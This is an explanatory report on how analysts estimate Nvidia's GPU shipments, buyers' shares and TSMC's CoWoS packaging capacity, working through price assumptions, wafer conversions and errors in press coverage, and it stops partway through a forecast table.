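# Bank and market-research estimates of Nvidia GPU shipments and TSMC CoWoS capacity

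## What is estimated, who estimates it, and what the companies disclose

Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but publishes no regular count of the chips it ships and does not say how many each buyer receives. TSMC does not publish its capacity for CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), the packaging process that the chips need. Banks, market-research firms and a few independent groups estimate these figures, and journalists and researchers use the estimates to judge how much computing power each AI company has.

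In a widely quoted estimate from December 2024, the market-research firm Omdia put Microsoft's purchases of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year at about 485,000, more than twice its figure for any other buyer. Nvidia declined to comment, as Confino (2024) reported in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*. Outsiders have to estimate such a number because neither company regularly publishes it. Microsoft discloses its total capital spending but not how much goes on AI chips, and Nvidia discloses its sales in dollars but not in units. Omdia's analysts used capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information, according to Longport's *"Big Card Buyer" Microsoft*, which relays the Financial Times story that made the figures public. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the purchases would come to almost $15 billion, according to Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia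 accelerators*. It remained unclear how many of the chips served Microsoft itself and how many served its partner OpenAI.

### From wafer to data center

To make GPUs (graphics processing units), TSMC prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Other manufacturers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the CoWoS step, TSMC mounts dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, then fixes that layer to a substrate that connects it to the rest of the computer. The result is a package, the finished chip that goes into a server. A server maker or Nvidia itself builds the packages into servers or whole racks (Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 packages), and a cloud company installs the racks in a data center.

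Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI computing power, assumes that TSMC makes a chip's dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. On that assumption, chips that shipped in calendar 2025 drew on die production from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not run in a data center until weeks or months later. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that the lag between Nvidia's sale and deployment at the cloud company CoreWeave was one quarter in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year.

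An analyst can count at several points on this path. Each count needs its own assumptions before it becomes a number of GPUs.

| Stage | What an analyst can count | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the dies | Silicon wafers | Working dies per wafer, dies per package |
| TSMC packages them | CoWoS wafers | Packages per wafer, losses in packaging, Nvidia's share of capacity |
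| Nvidia sells to a direct customer | Dollars | Average selling price, revenue from other products |
| A server maker builds the system | Servers or racks | GPUs per system, systems awaiting delivery |
| A cloud company installs it | Capital spending, electrical power, occasionally GPUs | Cost or power per GPU, share of other equipment |

A CoWoS wafer is the disc on which TSMC assembles packages, separate from the wafers that the dies came from. As packages get larger, fewer fit on each CoWoS wafer.

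In this report, "GPU" means one package unless otherwise noted. A Hopper package has one GPU die and a Blackwell package has two, and Nvidia has counted dies rather than packages in some public statements. Hopper (the H100, the H200 and the weaker H20 for China) was Nvidia's main generation in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell (the B200 and B300) largely displaced it in 2025, and the first systems with the next generation, Rubin, had shipped by the time Nvidia announced its results on November 17, 2026. Newer chips do more work each, so counts alone are a poor way to compare computing power across generations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts counts to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

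Analysts watch CoWoS closely because it has limited how many AI chips the industry could make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced dies. Chipmakers could in principle have diverted die production from phones and PCs to AI, but there was almost no spare packaging capacity. As long as packaging is the main constraint, an estimate of CoWoS capacity also sets a rough ceiling on GPU output. That ceiling matters less if something else runs short first, and the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce described TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer capacity as scarce too in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026).

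### What Nvidia and TSMC publish

Nvidia discloses its revenue in detail. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its data center revenue was $107.6 billion. It also separates compute revenue (processors and systems) from networking. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave analysts figures of $60 billion for compute and $15 billion for networking to use in their models. Anyone who divides data center revenue by the price of a GPU without first subtracting networking will count too many GPUs. This error has grown as networking's share of data center revenue has risen. The growth rates in Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* imply that the share was less than a tenth in the quarter to January 2025, and by April 2026 it was a fifth.

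Nvidia's dates are easy to misread because its fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026, which Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers, ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, so it nearly coincides with calendar 2025. The current quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. That would make the quarter about 8% longer than usual.

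Nvidia discloses much less about its customers. Its filings give the largest direct customers' shares of revenue but don't name them. Three of them accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026). A direct customer may be a server maker that passes the chips on, so these percentages don't necessarily correspond to companies like Microsoft or Meta.

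Since May 2026 Nvidia has also divided its data center revenue into "Hyperscale" (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and a category for AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. In the first version of this breakdown, Hyperscale revenue for the quarter to January 2026 was $33.8 billion, or 54% of the data center total. One quarter later Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised the earlier figures to match. This raised Hyperscale revenue for the January quarter to $42.2 billion, or 68%. A researcher who reads "Hyperscale" as the five companies usually called hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta) could now credit them with billions of dollars of other companies' purchases.

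Nvidia's revenue has also become harder to track by location. Nvidia listed Singapore among its revenue locations until mid-2025, then dropped it. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, also reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The precise focus is unclear, and an investigation does not mean that anyone has done wrong, but every estimate that starts from revenue depends on those accounts.

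TSMC reports revenue by type of manufacturing process, which lets analysts estimate the number of advanced wafers. It reports no equivalent figure for packaging. In May 2026 the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. That compounds to roughly a nineteenfold increase over five years, but analysts can't convert it into a number of wafers without a starting level.

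Nvidia and TSMC do not regularly publish GPU shipments by model, the prices and final owners of those GPUs, or CoWoS wafers per month. Nvidia occasionally announces a cumulative number of GPUs, which estimators can check their figures against.

### Who makes the estimates, and who pays

Sell-side analysts at Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Mizuho publish forecasts for the banks' investor clients, who pay through trading commissions or research fees. The clients mostly want to know whether Nvidia or TSMC will earn more than the market expects, and the analysts estimate numbers of GPUs or CoWoS wafers to help answer that. They base these estimates partly on supply-chain checks, which are enquiries among equipment makers, packaging firms, server assemblers and other suppliers. The analysts have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies they cover, because they want access to management and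 their banks may want other business there. All eight outside participants listed for Nvidia's May 2026 call came from banks or investment-research firms.

Omdia, TrendForce, DIGITIMES and IDC are market-research firms that sell reports, data and consulting, largely to technology companies. TrendForce's *Why subscribe?* page describes the product as market intelligence for business decisions. A client that plans its production around a forecast has good reason to care whether it is right. But a striking number in a free press release also advertises the paid report, and most people see only the press release.

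SemiAnalysis, a research company that grew out of a newsletter about chips, earns its money from subscriptions, data sales and consulting. Its clients include investors and technology companies. Epoch AI relies mainly on grants and donations. It gives its data away and publishes its methods and error ranges, and the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom. This openness makes its work much easier to check than a bank's, but the work is not independent of the banks and consultancies because it uses their estimates as inputs.

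Most bank and consultancy reports go only to paying clients. Everyone else sees a line or two in a newspaper, which is more likely to include the number than the assumptions behind it. After the Financial Times published Omdia's estimate for Microsoft, Fortune, Heise and many others repeated it with at most a sentence on how Omdia had made it.

"According to TrendForce" can refer to a forecast by the firm's own research teams or to an article from TrendForce News, the news service it has run since 2023. The news service "operates independently from our research team" and often relays reports from Taiwanese newspapers. Both appear under the same name on the same website.

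*TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), published by TrendForce's news service in June 2026, shows how easily outside estimates can be mistaken for TrendForce's own. The forecast that the gap would narrow by the end of 2026 came from unnamed "institutional investors" cited by the newspaper Economic Daily News, which was also the source for an estimate of TSMC's monthly capacity. The article separately gives TrendForce's own forecast, that the severe shortage would begin to moderate by 2027. In April, the research team had more cautiously expected the shortage to "begin to ease slightly" by then. A writer who cites TrendForce for a gap that halves within 2026 is therefore citing the unnamed investors. In Taiwanese business reporting, "institutional investors" often includes brokerage analysts, so an English-speaking reader can mistake a bank's own number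 for a second, independent estimate.

### From purchases to ownership

Epoch AI's work on who owns the world's AI chips uses Omdia's 485,000 figure for Microsoft to estimate a share of Nvidia's revenue, not as a chip count. Microsoft accounts for about 40% of Omdia's total for the five hyperscalers, and Epoch AI assumes that the five together made up 45% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. That puts Microsoft's share of the revenue at 18%. Epoch AI settles on 19%, the figure Bloomberg's analysts had reached. Data center sales were about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was roughly 21%.

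Epoch AI then gives Microsoft a matching share of the chips that Nvidia sold outside China, adjusted slightly upward because large buyers pay less. If hyperscalers account for half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10%, they get about 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the market average. There was no comparable new analyst breakdown for 2025, so Epoch AI kept Microsoft's share at 21% after checking it against the company's capital spending and finding it plausible.

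This step uses only the proportions between Omdia's counts, so the result would be the same if Omdia had counted every hyperscaler's chips 20% too low. But an error in Microsoft's number relative to Meta's or Amazon's would carry into the ownership estimate, though the Bloomberg figure would reduce it. Because Epoch AI reuses the 2024 shares for 2025, the error could also affect that year's estimate.

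Epoch AI also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, as well as those of AMD and Huawei. On that basis, it concludes that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, so ownership figures don't show how much they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added separate estimates for five leading AI developers, including OpenAI.

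## From Nvidia's revenue to GPUs per customer

The total number of GPUs that Epoch AI allocates among owners comes from a separate estimate of Nvidia's sales, which is based on dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI's published model shows each step.

### Revenue divided by price

Epoch AI works quarter by quarter. It begins with Nvidia's compute revenue, which leaves out networking, and takes off a little for software and cloud services, which Nvidia includes in the same figure. Those brought in about $2 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99% of compute revenue. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip models and divides each model's revenue by an average selling price. For one model in one quarter:

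GPUs shipped = (compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of hardware revenue) ÷ average selling price

Splitting the revenue takes some judgement, because Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by model. Its executives say a good deal about the mix on earnings calls. For instance, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and at nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the next quarter. Other parts of the split are rougher. Nvidia never separated the H200 from the H100, so Epoch AI treats them as one product. Epoch AI also sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, to zero, although one analyst had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. Any L40 revenue therefore counts as H100 revenue in the model.

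Fiscal 2025 is a convenient example because it ran from February 2024 to January 2025, almost the same period covered by Omdia's count of Microsoft's purchases. The arithmetic below is a simplified illustration, not Epoch AI's own calculation.

| Fiscal 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Compute revenue | 102.3 |
| Software and cloud, at about 3% | −3 |
| Blackwell | −11 |
| H20 | −12 |
| Left for the H100 and H200 | about 76 |

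Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20 chips in 2024 for a little over $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 or H200 that year was between $25,000 and $32,000, with a central value of $28,200. At those prices, $76 billion would buy 2.4 million GPUs at $32,000 each, 2.7 million at $28,200, or 3.0 million at $25,000.

The price affects the total far more than any other input. Moving from the top of the price range to the bottom would add more than 650,000 GPUs. If software and cloud made up 5% of compute revenue instead of 1%, the total would fall by about 145,000. Moving $2 billion from the H20 to the H100 would add about 70,000.

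### What a GPU costs

Nvidia may not have announced a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, when it gave one for an A100 server. Large buyers have since negotiated in private, and analysts have had to work from leaks, resellers' listings and estimates of what the parts cost.

Epoch AI collected reports of H100 prices ranging from $20,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that Nvidia charged $195,000 for the eight GPUs in a server, or about $24,000 each. By September 2024 it put the price at $20,000 to $23,000, after a cut. CNBC gave analysts' range as $25,000 to $40,000, without specifying whether that meant the chip alone or a share of a whole server. An article on Omdia's server research, *Nvidia now plays kingmaker in the server court, says Omdia* (2024), gave a price of about $21,000. At that price, the $76 billion would correspond to 3.6 million GPUs, well outside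 the range in the example.

Much of this spread comes from mixing up chip and server prices. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GPU at $24,000, or about $34,000 with the rest of the server included, a premium of 38%. Nvidia earns that premium only when it sells the complete server. When Dell or Supermicro builds the server, most of the premium goes to them and their suppliers. In one 2023 estimate, complete servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, which would make the non-GPU parts less than a tenth of the total. The right divisor is therefore somewhat above the price of a bare chip and well below the price per GPU of a finished server. This is one reason Epoch AI's range for 2024 is higher than SemiAnalysis's prices. The low end, $25,000, is also the average implied by Nvidia's round figures for Hopper sales.

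The price of the H200 is also uncertain. It has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory against the H100's 80, and that memory costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so an H200 costs Nvidia about $1,000 more to make. Nvidia's gross margin on GPUs is around 75%, so a chip sells for about four times what it costs to make. At that margin, the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price, but SemiAnalysis listed both chips at $24,000 in 2024. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from the middle of that year, so this uncertainty affects a large part of the revenue.

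Most buyers of Blackwell GPUs buy whole racks, and estimates of the rack price differ. SemiAnalysis puts the GB200 version of the NVL72 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC has put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. The hardware site TechPowerUp reported an earlier HSBC estimate of about $3 million, but wrongly described the rack as holding 72 GB200 "superchips". It holds 36, each with two GPUs. Using TechPowerUp's description would halve the estimated price per GPU from about $42,000 to $21,000, and so double the number of GPUs estimated from the same revenue.

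A rack price is also too high to use unadjusted, because part of it counts as networking revenue and other suppliers provide some of the components. To account for this, Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the newer GB300. For a given amount of GB200 revenue, the low price gives 27% more GPUs than the high price.

Press reports of individual deals imply very different prices for the same chip. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each, according to one report. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI considers the Oracle figures inconsistent with each other and suggests that the $40 billion may cover a larger project or equipment other than computers.

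### Who bought them

Omdia's figures for 2024 are the best-known attempt to break down Nvidia's sales by buyer. Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*, a copy of the Financial Times story, gives most of them. Data Center Dynamics adds a joint figure for xAI and Tesla, and Epoch AI gives the figure for Oracle. The table lists them alongside Bloomberg analysts' estimates of buyers' shares of Nvidia's total revenue and Epoch AI's conversion of Omdia's counts into revenue shares.

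| Buyer | Omdia: Hopper GPUs, 2024 | Omdia's count as a share of Nvidia's revenue | Bloomberg's share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% |
| ByteDance | about 230,000, including H20s | | |
| Tencent | about 230,000, including H20s | | |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 | | |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
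| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | |

ByteDance and Tencent rank above Meta only because the table counts packages. The weaker H20 sold for about $12,000 in 2024. If all of ByteDance's GPUs were H20s, it spent about $2.8 billion on them, while Meta would have spent about $6.3 billion at $28,200 per GPU. Confino calls the two Chinese companies Nvidia's next largest customers after Microsoft, which is true by Omdia's chip counts but probably not by spending or computing power.

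Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts to fit Bloomberg's total, so the closeness of the last two columns shows agreement only in the proportions between companies. Microsoft buys 2.2 times as much as Meta in Omdia's figures and 2.0 times as much in Bloomberg's, which is good agreement for estimates of this kind. The gap is wider for Google, with Microsoft buying 2.9 times as much in Omdia's figures and 3.4 times as much in Bloomberg's. Bloomberg's own numbers had shifted by a similar amount within months. In August 2024 its analysts put Alphabet, Google's parent, at 7% and Amazon at 6%, but by January 2025 they ranked Amazon higher.

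Bloomberg compiles its shares from company reports, presentations and news stories, according to Catenaa's *Nvidia's Rise Fueled By Fellow Magnificient Seven Members* (2025). Its analysts already had Microsoft at 19% four months before the Financial Times published Omdia's counts, so they can't have copied that story. Earlier still, Business Insider reported that Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS had inferred from Nvidia's disclosures that Microsoft accounted for 19% of revenue in fiscal 2024, the year before. Bloomberg may have drawn on the same disclosures, so the three estimates that agree on Microsoft perhaps have only two independent sources.

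Omdia's five hyperscalers bought 1.2 million Hopper GPUs between them, which is 44% of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that the revenue method gives in the worked example, at $28,200 each. Their share would be half at $32,000 and about 39% at $25,000. Uncertainty about the price therefore makes any one buyer's share of Nvidia's output uncertain, even if Omdia's count for that buyer is exactly right.

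### What Omdia has explained

Omdia publicly explains its method only in the sentence about capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain intelligence. Mora describes the supply-chain intelligence as "channel and vendor information" in *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*. Omdia sells the detailed data in products that include a quarterly tracker of the processors in data center servers, which is on its list of server research.

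Press accounts of the 2024 figures give no margin of error. They also don't explain how Omdia converts a company's capital spending into a number of chips, or what its analysts do when two kinds of evidence conflict. It is unclear whether a GPU counts as bought when Nvidia ships it, when the server maker delivers it or when the buyer installs it. In a year of rapid growth, a lag of one quarter could move many thousands of GPUs from one year to the next. The Financial Times published the figures in December, so the 2024 total must have included some forecasting.

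Omdia has explained a little more of its reasoning about supply. In late 2023 Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $14.5 billion. Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis wrote in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027* that this matched Omdia's expectations and indicated that Nvidia had shipped "nearly half a million H100 and A100 GPUs". Omdia was therefore using Nvidia's revenue, at least as a check on its total. Its 2024 server figures also fit Nvidia's revenue. Omdia estimated that companies would spend $229 billion on servers that year, with 43%, or about $98 billion, going to Nvidia. Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025 was $102.3 billion. This supports Omdia's total, but it also means that Omdia's and Epoch AI's estimates both rely partly on Nvidia's accounts. Omdia's split between customers relies more on private information and is much harder for outsiders to check.

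In February 2024, Omdia expected Nvidia to earn $87 billion from data center GPUs that year, up from an estimated $34 billion in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the 'kingmaker,' says analyst firm Omdia*. The forecast was probably too low, though Nvidia's compute revenue isn't an exact test of it because that revenue includes some products other than GPUs.

### How a year's purchases became a quarter's

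News coverage distorted Omdia's figures for 2023. That November, Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta would each get 150,000 H100s, three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* treated these customer figures as a breakdown of the half a million GPUs that Nvidia had shipped in the third quarter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* repeated the story but left out the A100s, counting all 500,000 GPUs as H100s.

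PC Gamer checked the figure of 500,000 chips against Nvidia's revenue. It reasoned that at $20,000 to $40,000 each, the chips would bring in $10 billion to $20 billion, and the reported $14.5 billion was near the middle of that range. But the price range is so wide that any count between about 360,000 and 725,000 would have been consistent with the reported revenue.

Other outlets reported the period correctly. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) reported that Omdia expected Microsoft and Meta to receive more than 150,000 H100s each "by the year's end". Maruccia's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* and Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs*, which cites a report in The Register, gave the same deadline.

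The numbers also fit the full-year reading better. Tom's Hardware listed 150,000 GPUs each for Meta and Microsoft and 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent. These add up to exactly 500,000, which may be why the two sets of figures seemed to belong together. But the quarterly total included A100s, and if these six companies had taken all 500,000 GPUs as H100s in one quarter, there would have been no A100s in the total and no GPUs left for other buyers.

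Omdia's later estimates also suggest that 150,000 is an annual figure. Microsoft's purchases in 2024 were more than triple those of 2023, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft buys nearly 500,000 Nvidia flagship chips in 2024* (2024). A third of 485,000 is about 162,000, so Microsoft must have bought fewer than that in all of 2023. Treating 150,000 as a quarterly rate would give 600,000 GPUs for that year and wrongly imply that Microsoft's purchases fell in 2024.

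The Information showed Omdia's chart of projected shipments by customer, which covered H100s and H800s (an earlier version for China), to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". That supports the general ranking more than the numbers. The Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES also projected shipments for 2023, of about 172,000 high-end AI servers from all makers, or about 1.4 million GPUs at eight per server. It expected Microsoft to receive the most, whereas Omdia had Microsoft level with Meta.

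Omdia estimated that Nvidia had shipped over 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of that year. It assumed that each GPU weighed an average of just over 3 kilograms with its heatsink, which implies about 300,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware doubted that weight. The plug-in card version of the H100 weighs 1.2 kilograms, and a module comparable to the main version weighs about 2 kilograms with its heatsink. If Nvidia shipped four modules for every card, the average would be 1.84 kilograms, and 900 tons would be about 489,000 GPUs.

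That larger number would be a mistake, however, because Omdia had calculated the total weight from its count of GPUs. If Tom's Hardware was right about the weight of each GPU, Omdia's count would still be 300,000, but the total weight would be about 550 tons.

Nvidia's revenue is a better test of Omdia's count of 300,000 H100s. Data center revenue was $10.3 billion in Nvidia's nearest fiscal quarter, and compute made up about 82% of it over that fiscal year, so compute revenue was probably around $8.4 billion. That is $28,000 for each of 300,000 H100s, which leaves nothing for the A100s Nvidia was still selling in quantity. Omdia's count is possible if H100s sold for about $24,000, as SemiAnalysis estimated at the time, but it doesn't fit Epoch AI's average price of about $30,700 for 2023. Either Omdia's count or Epoch AI's average must be off, or the quarter was unusual.

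### After 2024

Omdia's 2024 table is still the main public source for GPU counts by customer. Epoch AI had no newer table in April 2026, so it adjusted the 2024 shares for 2025. It left Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue unchanged, raised Meta's from 11% to about 13%, and put Amazon and Google at about 9% each and Oracle at 7 to 8%.

These figures are inferences, and some are weaker than others. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google equal shares for lack of better data, although both were rapidly expanding production of their own chips and could have changed their Nvidia purchases by different amounts. Its only source for Oracle in 2024 was Omdia's estimate of 125,000 GPUs. Press reports help a little. According to one from January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, but customers later delayed or canceled some of those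 orders because the racks overheated.

### Buying a GPU and using one

Even a perfectly accurate table of purchases wouldn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI trained its o1 model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so some of the computing power from the 485,000 GPUs in Omdia's estimate for Microsoft went to OpenAI. Adding a separate figure for OpenAI's GPUs to Microsoft's would count those chips twice. Oracle's cloud customers include OpenAI and ByteDance, and xAI trained its Grok 2 model on chips that Oracle owned.

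Microsoft also rents GPUs, which a count of its purchases from Nvidia would not include. According to Catenaa, Microsoft accounted for 72% of the cloud company CoreWeave's revenue in early 2025. CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. If Microsoft's share of the GPUs matched its share of the revenue, it was renting around 180,000, more than a third of the number Omdia estimates it bought in 2024. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) reported that a deal worth about $23 billion with the British company Nscale would give Microsoft access to about 200,000 GB300s.

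## From packaging wafers to GPUs

An estimate that starts from packaging depends on how many CoWoS wafers the industry can process, how many of them go to Nvidia and how many GPUs each wafer holds. It doesn't require Nvidia's average selling price.

### How analysts estimate capacity

TSMC has to tell equipment makers what it will need long before it can package more chips. Early in 2026 it gave suppliers a forecast of its equipment needs for all of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. An analyst who talks to enough suppliers can therefore learn roughly what TSMC plans for the following year.

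Morgan Stanley also uses TSMC's factory plans to forecast CoWoS capacity. In November 2025 the bank reported that TSMC would add 20,000 wafers a month of 3-nanometer production, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Taiwan to secure supply for Rubin. It reasoned that TSMC would therefore need more packaging and expected the new packaging lines to go into the AP8 plant, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). In May 2026 the bank's analysts found that TSMC was converting part of an older factory to make interposers, the layers of fine wiring on which the dies sit, and giving CoWoS some space it had meant for another packaging process. In *Taiwan Computex preview*, Chan, Yen and colleagues raised their forecast of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 from 160,000–170,000 wafers a month to 200,000.

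These methods are better for estimating TSMC's plans than its output, because TSMC still has to install the equipment and get it working, and it can change its plans. In July 2026 it had not yet divided its 2027 orders among equipment makers, and a machine ordered that month would arrive in February 2027 at the earliest.

The evidence is also easy to count twice. Chan and colleagues used their forecast of 200,000 wafers to raise their share-price target for AllRing, which makes CoWoS equipment, by 23%. The bank's higher sales forecast for AllRing is therefore not independent evidence that TSMC was expanding.

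### Dividing the wafers among customers

Morgan Stanley also estimates how many wafers each chip designer will use. In the version that Chan, Yen and colleagues published in *AI Supply Chain* on May 7, 2026, Nvidia uses 875,000 of the world's 1,479,000 CoWoS wafers that year, or 59%. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, uses 290,000, and AMD uses 130,000. According to a note, the figures come from the bank's "Asian supply chain checks, not from US covering analysts". Morgan Stanley's Nvidia analyst is on the US team, so the wafer counts may not match the bank's forecasts of Nvidia's revenue.

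The table lists 680,000 wafers for Nvidia at TSMC and 165,000 at other packaging companies. These add up to 845,000, but the table's total is 875,000. The difference of 30,000 wafers would hold about 420,000 Blackwell GPUs.

### Packages per wafer

The conversion itself is simple:

GPUs = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Yield is the share of packages that survive the process. Epoch AI uses the same relationship in reverse to work out how many wafers Nvidia's chips required. Morgan Stanley gives packages per wafer for each product but leaves out yield, so its "implied shipments" are upper limits.

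| Nvidia product, 2026 | CoWoS wafers | Packages per wafer | Packages before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | 75,000 | 27 | 2.0 million |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 390,000 | 14 | 5.5 million |
| R200 (Rubin) | 260,000 | 8 | 2.1 million |
| **These three GPUs** | **725,000** | | **9.6 million** |
| Vera CPU | 90,000 | 23 | 2.1 million |
| Spectrum/CPX (networking chips and a specialised processor) | 60,000 | not given | not given |

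Epoch AI puts the yield at 95 to 99% for the older form of CoWoS that the H200 uses, and somewhat lower for the form used in Blackwell. If 97% of the H200s and 93% of the other GPUs were packaged successfully, Nvidia would get about 9.0 million GPUs from its 2026 wafers. Given the eight-week lag between packaging and shipment, some would ship in early 2027.

The product mix matters much more than the yield. Multiplying all 875,000 wafers by the Blackwell figure of 14 would give 12.3 million GPUs, 28% more than the table implies before losses. As Nvidia moves to Rubin, it also needs more wafers to make the same number of GPUs. The 650,000 wafers for Blackwell and Rubin would make 7.5 million packages with the mix in the table, but only 5.2 million if all were used for Rubin.

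The Rubin figure warrants some caution because Morgan Stanley lists the same number of large dies and memory stacks for Rubin as for the B300, but doesn't explain why so many fewer Rubin packages fit on a wafer. There would be 2.6 million Rubin GPUs if ten packages fit on each wafer instead of eight.

Still, the bank seems to have used the same conversion for some time. In July 2025 it equated 510,000 Nvidia wafers at TSMC with 5.4 million chips, 2.4 million of them Rubin, according to gmt8press. At 8 Rubins or 14 Blackwells per wafer, those chips would need about 514,000 wafers. The bank's later GPU forecasts are higher because it expects more wafers, not more chips per wafer.

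### Why December's rate is not the year's average

Most capacity forecasts give the monthly rate that TSMC will reach in December. Multiplying that rate by twelve overstates the year's output whenever capacity is growing.

Suppose capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026. The average is 100,000 a month, or about 1.2 million wafers over the year. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 1.56 million, which is 30% too high. If an estimate assigned 59% of the extra 360,000 wafers to Nvidia and assumed they were used for B300s, it would count almost 3 million GPUs too many.

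Epoch AI avoids this by drawing a straight line between year-end figures and adding up the monthly capacity. Its estimates imply that the world had about 645,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity in 2025, whereas multiplying a year-end rate of 70,000 wafers a month by twelve would give 840,000. The straight line is still an approximation, because a new factory adds capacity in steps.

Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* makes the same distinction for 2026. It gives 140,000 wafers a month as the year-end rate and estimates that Nvidia had secured about 650,000 wafers, roughly half of the year's production. Dividing 650,000 by twelve times the year-end rate would understate Nvidia's share as 39%.

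### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to be 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and Morgan Stanley expected 93,000, according to Zhitong Finance's *The AI supply chain is being dismantled again* (2025). Forecasts made a year later were far higher.

IDC's figure comes from *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), and Mizuho's comes from *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (TechNews, 2026). *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (东方财富网, 2026) relays what equipment makers told DIGITIMES in July. Morgan Stanley's latest forecast is in *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (金融界, 2026).

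| Date of forecast | Forecaster | TSMC wafers a month, end of 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | |
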